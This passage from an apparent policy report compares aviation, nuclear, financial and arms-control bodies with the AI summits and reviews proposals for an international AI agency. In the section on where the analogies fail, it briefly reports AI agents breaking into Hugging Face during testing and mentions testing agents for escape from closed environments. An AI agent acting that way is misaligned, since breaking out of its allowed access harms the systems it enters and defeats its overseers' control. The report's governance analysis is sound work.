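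## Comparison with aviation, nuclear, financial and arms control bodies

In other fields, governments have built international bodies with powers that no AI forum has. Aviation experts audit national regulators, nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium, and a task force on money laundering can make banks wary of an entire country. A series of summits on nuclear security was closer in form to the AI summits, as were talks on autonomous weapons in which any government can block a decision.

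### Aviation: opting out in public

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 members, founded under a 1944 treaty, the Chicago Convention. ICAO says it manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices on subjects such as pilots' licences and accident investigation.

Technical experts draft each new ICAO standard. A commission of specialists then reviews the draft, asks governments and industry for comments, and sends a final version to the ICAO Council, as Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* explains. This usually takes about two years. The Council's 36 member states adopt the standard by a two-thirds vote. It then takes effect unless a majority of all ICAO members object, so a single government cannot block it.

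A government can opt out of a standard, but Article 38 of the convention obliges it to notify ICAO of any difference between the standard and its own rules, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. If a new standard required pilots to have a medical check every year, a country that wanted to keep checking them every two years would have 60 days to report the difference, and ICAO would have to tell all the other members. They could then refuse to recognise that country's licences, according to the training company Sassofia (2026).

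This procedure avoids much of the trouble with consensus. In the earlier example of five states negotiating a rule for AI developers, all five ended up with a rule of 1 because state A would accept nothing stricter. Under ICAO's procedure, the other four could adopt a rule of 4, and A would have to declare that it fell short. A's eight developers would still not be bound by the stricter rule, but their foreign customers would know that A fell short of it.

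ICAO also audits whether each country has the laws, inspectors and technical staff to oversee its airlines. ICAO reported that the average score in 2025 was 69%. Countries were weakest at fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out continuing inspections.

ICAO cannot ground an unsafe airline, but governments can keep it out of their airports. In 2015 ICAO publicly flagged Thailand for poor safety oversight. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from opening US routes. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025. Kazakhstan is now seeking the same US rating. Comoglio (2026) reports in *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* that US officials have completed a five-day audit there, an important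 step towards letting Air Astana fly to the United States.

In 2025, scheduled airlines had 2.2 accidents per million departures, down from 2.6 a year earlier, and the number of fatal accidents fell from ten to four. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because one accident killed 260 people. Manufacturers, airlines and national regulators, not just ICAO, deserve much of the credit for the lower accident rate. But ICAO can calculate that rate because countries share a definition of an accident, whereas nobody can calculate a similar rate for AI agents.

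### Nuclear material: inspectors and a number

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its 35-member Board of Governors approves the system of checks, known as safeguards, which each country accepts in a binding agreement with the agency. Most countries must sign such an agreement because they belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

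A country under full safeguards declares what nuclear material it has and where. To check the declaration, inspectors count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples, and they leave seals and cameras behind. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb, and aim to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. AI has no such figure, and the ministers in Seoul did not say how much help with making a weapon would be too much.

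The first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq exploited this gap to hide a weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

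For 2022, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported on 134 countries that had accepted both full safeguards and the additional protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material in 74 of them was in peaceful use. For the other 60, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

The IAEA Board can find by majority vote that a country has broken its agreement and report the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and under a consensus rule either could have blocked the finding.

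But a finding does not make a country comply. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, the United States later joined in, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. In an earlier failure, inspectors discovered in 1992 that North Korea's declaration about plutonium did not match their samples, and the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Money laundering: peer reviews and public lists

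The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, without a founding treaty. Within a year, its members had agreed on forty recommendations, including that banks should identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to put them into their own laws.

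Experts from other countries visit each country to review its laws and how well they work, and the FATF publishes the results. If it finds serious weaknesses, it can agree on an action plan with the government and put the country on a public list of places under increased monitoring, known as the grey list. The worst cases go on a black list, and the FATF can then ask its members to restrict financial dealings with them.

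The FATF put Pakistan on its grey list in June 2018 with a plan of 27 tasks, mainly about terrorist financing. Pakistan was supposed to finish them by September 2019 but needed several extensions. Parliament passed new laws, and in 2020 a court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. In June 2021 the FATF added seven tasks on money laundering. Pakistan completed all 34 a year later, reviewers visited to check, and the FATF took it off the list in October 2022.

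The listing imposed costs without any court or treaty. Foreign banks examine payments from a listed country more carefully, which makes trade and borrowing slower and more expensive. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a listing reduces capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output. The exact figure is uncertain because listed countries often have other economic problems, but the financial harm helps to explain why Pakistan's government worked through such a long list of requirements. The listing may not have solved the problem permanently, since Pakistan had already spent three years on the grey list before leaving it in 2015.

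The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can list countries even though it decides by consensus, which suggests that consensus alone does not explain weak AI declarations. However, a single objection does not necessarily block an FATF decision. In February 2018, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey reportedly opposed listing Pakistan, but once China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections, Turkey could not prevent the listing alone.

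Powerful countries have less to fear from the Financial Action Task Force's lists. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, yet the country has never been on the grey list. A similar list for AI might work well on a small country with carelessly run data centres but poorly on the United States or China.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

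President Barack Obama invited leaders from 47 countries to Washington in April 2010 to discuss how to keep terrorists from obtaining material for a nuclear bomb. More summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Like the AI summits, these meetings had no treaty, permanent staff or budget of their own, and each produced a communiqué by consensus. The communiqués were often vague. In 2010, for example, the leaders supported securing "all vulnerable nuclear material" within four years, but they didn't define "vulnerable".

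Governments also made individual pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts". In 2010 Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, by the next summit. The last shipment left for Russia in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul. Ukraine did not need other governments to approve the wording of its pledge. The pledge specified what Ukraine would do and by when, and outsiders could check the result.

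Groups of willing countries made joint pledges, known as "gift baskets". In The Hague, 35 of the 53 participating countries promised to follow the IAEA's security guidelines in their national rules and to invite outside reviews. China, India, Pakistan and Russia stayed out, but they could not weaken the pledge because it did not need their agreement. China and India joined later.

Governments made 67 pledges at the first nuclear security summit and had fulfilled about 80% of them by the second, according to a count by the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security. In 2016 the White House reported that participants had carried out nearly three-quarters of the more than 260 national pledges from the first three summits. By comparison, 60% of the companies that signed the Seoul AI safety commitments had published a safety framework a month after the deadline.

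The nuclear figures probably overstate what the summits achieved, because governments chose their own pledges and some had already started the work. The United States had been helping countries remove dangerous nuclear material for years. Ukraine is better evidence that a summit can change a decision, because it had long resisted American requests to give up its uranium.

At the last nuclear security summit, which Russia did not attend, leaders adopted action plans for five organisations and partnerships, including the UN, the IAEA and Interpol. A contact group of officials kept meeting afterwards, and countries could still join the joint pledge from The Hague through the IAEA. Five weeks after the summit, a stronger version of the main treaty on protecting nuclear material took effect, eleven years after governments had agreed on it. Leaders had used the summits to press countries to ratify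 it.

However, the regular pressure from heads of government ended with the summits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, found in 2020 that progress on nuclear security had slowed considerably, and in 2023 that conditions had worsened in many countries. Hostility between Russia and the West also made cooperation harder, so the end of the summits is only part of the explanation.

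The New Delhi hosts used a similar method, asking countries to join the summit's initiatives separately from the declaration. But a country that supports a charter on access to AI has not said what it will do by the next summit, so other governments cannot check then whether it has done it. If Ukraine had failed to do what it promised, 50 other governments would have seen it.

### Autonomous weapons: a consensus rule at work

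The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, any of which can block a decision. Governments add rules on particular weapons in separate protocols, such as the one that bans blinding lasers. Since 2014 they have also discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention.

In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva for a week to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules or open to negotiating them. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026).

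The public rarely sees how a summit declaration loses its content. This time Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the changes almost hour by hour:

| When | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
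| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so it is not neutral in tone, but other reports describe the same outcome. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The International Committee of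 the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more cautious and spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts at least have a defined task and a deadline, whereas nobody was assigned to draft the Seoul risk thresholds.

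However, the expert group also works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block the next step. Farge reports that some observers want countries to consider negotiating elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did this after similar frustrations and secured binding treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either one.

### How the bodies compare

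The table uses the same six questions as for the summit declarations. The ICAO budget figure comes from ICAO (2025), a proposal to its members for 376.6 million Canadian dollars over 2026 to 2028.

| | ICAO | IAEA safeguards | FATF | Nuclear Security Summits | Autonomous weapons talks | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Each member state | Each state with an agreement | Each country | The state or group that made the pledge | A group of government experts | Usually all signatories together |
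| What they do | Apply standards or report differences | Declare nuclear material and admit inspectors | Put the recommendations into law and practice | Carry out their own pledges | Draft an instrument | Mostly cooperate |
| At what threshold | Set in individual standards | For example, 8 kg of plutonium | Ratings in peer reviews | Varied by pledge | None yet | None |
| By when | Date set for each standard | Regular reporting dates | Deadlines in action plans | Often the next summit | 2028 | Rarely stated |
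| Who checks | ICAO auditors and other states | IAEA inspectors | Experts from other countries | Mostly the states themselves | Nobody yet | Nobody |
| What follows a failure | Publicity; possible loss of foreign routes | Report to the Security Council; possible sanctions | Public listing; costlier finance | Embarrassment | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Secretariat | Permanent, in Montreal | Permanent, in Vienna | Permanent, in Paris | None | Small UN support unit | None |
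| Budget | About 126 million Canadian dollars a year (proposed) | Over €400 million a year | Much smaller; members pay | None of its own | Small; parties to the treaty pay | None of its own |
| Years from founding to first binding rule | About four (1944 to 1948) | About two (1957 to 1959, first safeguards agreement) | No binding rules; first recommendations after one year | None in six years | None since 2014 | None since 2023 |

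A treaty seems to matter less than having one party that checks compliance and another with a reason to act on the findings. The autonomous weapons talks take place under a treaty but have produced no rule, while the FATF can get countries to change their laws without a treaty. Bodies whose rules are backed by penalties rely on outsiders to impose them. Foreign governments refuse landing rights, banks delay payments, and the Security Council imposes sanctions.

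For AI, the outsiders could be insurers, cloud companies or governments that buy models. A health ministry, for example, could refuse to buy from a developer without an adequate safety framework, but it would first need a trustworthy list of the developers that had one.

### Where the analogies fail

AI models are software, so nobody can guard them the way they guard plutonium. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the store, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. There would also be no practical way to count copies of open-weight models.

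Belfield replies that training a frontier model is a very physical process, even if the result is not. He estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Such a site would be hard to hide from inspectors. Many steps in the AI supply chain also have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59.

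This answer is stronger for training than for what happens afterwards. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing models it had already trained. An inspector who had approved the training might have had no reason to examine the test environment. Belfield also acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers could train powerful models with less computing power or across many smaller sites.

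Keeping pace with AI is a harder problem. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that the length of programming tasks agents could reliably complete roughly tripled within a year. If that pace continued, the tasks would be nine times as long by the end of ICAO's usual two-year process, and a standard based on today's agents would be obsolete before it took effect.

Governments can partly avoid this by separating the lasting part of a rule from the part that changes. They might agree that every developer must test whether its agents can escape a closed environment, and let a technical committee update the tests every three months. The committee would still need staff, money and authority, all of which the AI summits lack.

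Frontier AI developers are easier to inspect in one respect, because there are few of them. Belfield counts five to ten companies that matter most, whereas ICAO has to monitor aviation in 193 countries. A small team could learn a great deal about so few companies.

But most of these firms are in the United States and China, the countries best able to resist inspection. The IAEA can inspect only some civilian sites in the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and does its fullest checks in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect least in the two countries where most of the firms are based.

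Aviation is a more hopeful comparison, since the United States and China both accept ICAO's audits. Their airlines want to land abroad, and no airline benefits when another country's air traffic control fails. AI companies also want foreign customers, so the EU has some influence over American developers. But a company can train and use a dangerous model internally without selling anything abroad.

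### Proposals to make the summits more formal

Velasco and colleagues published the most detailed plan for the summits a week before the Paris meeting. Besides the small permanent staff and the steering group of hosts, they proposed dividing the summits into two tracks.

The first track would deal only with governing the most advanced AI. It might include Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly only as observers. A committee of the first-track governments would maintain a multi-year plan and set that track's agenda. The second track would be open to many more countries and deal with the benefits of AI, on an agenda chosen by the host.

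Summits would take place every year, with smaller meetings of ministers and specialists in between to follow up on earlier promises. Hosting would rotate between regions, and first-track countries in each region would bid for it.

This plan would have helped most in Paris. France could have devoted the second track to culture, investment and public interest AI, while the committee kept the unfinished work on risk thresholds on the first track's agenda. A government that wanted to abandon that work would have had to persuade the committee, rather than rely on the host to leave it out of the draft.

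The plan also has weaknesses, several of which Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. Excluded countries may see the first track as a club for the powerful, and the suggested list includes no African or Latin American countries. Formal rules could discourage hosts, because leaders put effort into a summit partly for the chance to shape it. Placing the secretariat at an existing organisation could cause mistrust, since China, for example, does not belong to the OECD.

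The memo recommends neutral venues so that rival powers will attend, but this conflicts with its rule that only first-track countries may host. Switzerland, a traditional neutral venue and the next host, is not on the suggested list.

A smaller group would still include the most reluctant governments. The United States, China and India would all be in the first track, and any of them could weaken the text if the track worked by consensus. Adding individual and joint pledges like those of the Nuclear Security Summits, which need no general agreement, could strengthen the plan and give follow-up meetings specific commitments to review.

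Giving AI companies seats would bring in expertise but also let them influence the rules that apply to them. Two of the memo's authors worked for Google DeepMind. The memo states that not every author necessarily agreed with every recommendation, so its long author list doesn't prove that the companies or Chinese institutions on it support the plan.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

The UN Secretary-General, the Pope and several AI companies and academics raised the idea of an international AI agency in 2023. According to Belfield, Anne Bouverot later proposed a world AI organisation that would set binding standards and rules for audits. She then ran the Paris summit, whose statement contains no such plan. The Call for Control of September 2026 asked UN members only to explore creating an institution.

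Belfield offers a fuller design. His International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier models, check whether developers follow them, and help more countries benefit from AI. The third task gives countries without AI companies a reason to join, as the IAEA's help with nuclear medicine and energy does. He expects the agency to develop over years or decades, in five steps:

1. Government institutes test frontier models.
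2. The institutes share data and develop common methods.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on thresholds and safeguards.
4. Officials compare companies' published promises with what they do, and try out remote monitoring.
5. Inspectors visit large data centres.

Remote monitoring could work by sending calculations to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with a training run the company had not reported. The monitor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was calculating, which would protect trade secrets.

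Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to help the agency enforce its standards. Only countries that met those standards could import the most advanced AI chips, so a country that wanted to build a large data centre would have a strong reason to admit inspectors.

Belfield also considers the common criticism that governments disagree too much about the danger. He thinks tests of new models can supply the missing evidence. The July break-in gave governments some evidence of this kind, and several became more worried. But the US government continued to oppose new global structures, so the disagreement is partly about who should have power over AI, not only how dangerous it is.

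Other critics call the IAEA itself a failure. Belfield replies that most assessments find it very successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance. North Korea and Iran show that the agency can detect a violation without being able to stop it. This limit is a reason to expect less from an AI agency, but it hardly justifies doing without inspectors.

The chip agreement would give most power to the countries that make and export advanced chips, and it would do little to restrain the United States, which has both the leading developers and the best access to chips. China would probably see it as an extension of American export controls. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which calls for a system centred on the UN, argues that export controls have not effectively limited the spread of AI and may weaken the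 countries that impose them.

Belfield describes another design, the International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. It would resemble ICAO and the FATF more than the IAEA, because it would judge whether a country regulates its developers properly instead of inspecting the developers itself. This would be less intrusive, and countries could enforce it by restricting trade with jurisdictions that failed its assessment. But it depends on national regulators, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law for an auditor to assess.

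Belfield's roadmap has stalled at the third step. Government institutes have tested frontier models and run joint exercises, but the summits have not produced thresholds for an agency to apply. The IAEA also began with narrow rules, however, and an AI agency could start by collecting incident reports before anyone agrees on limits to model capability.
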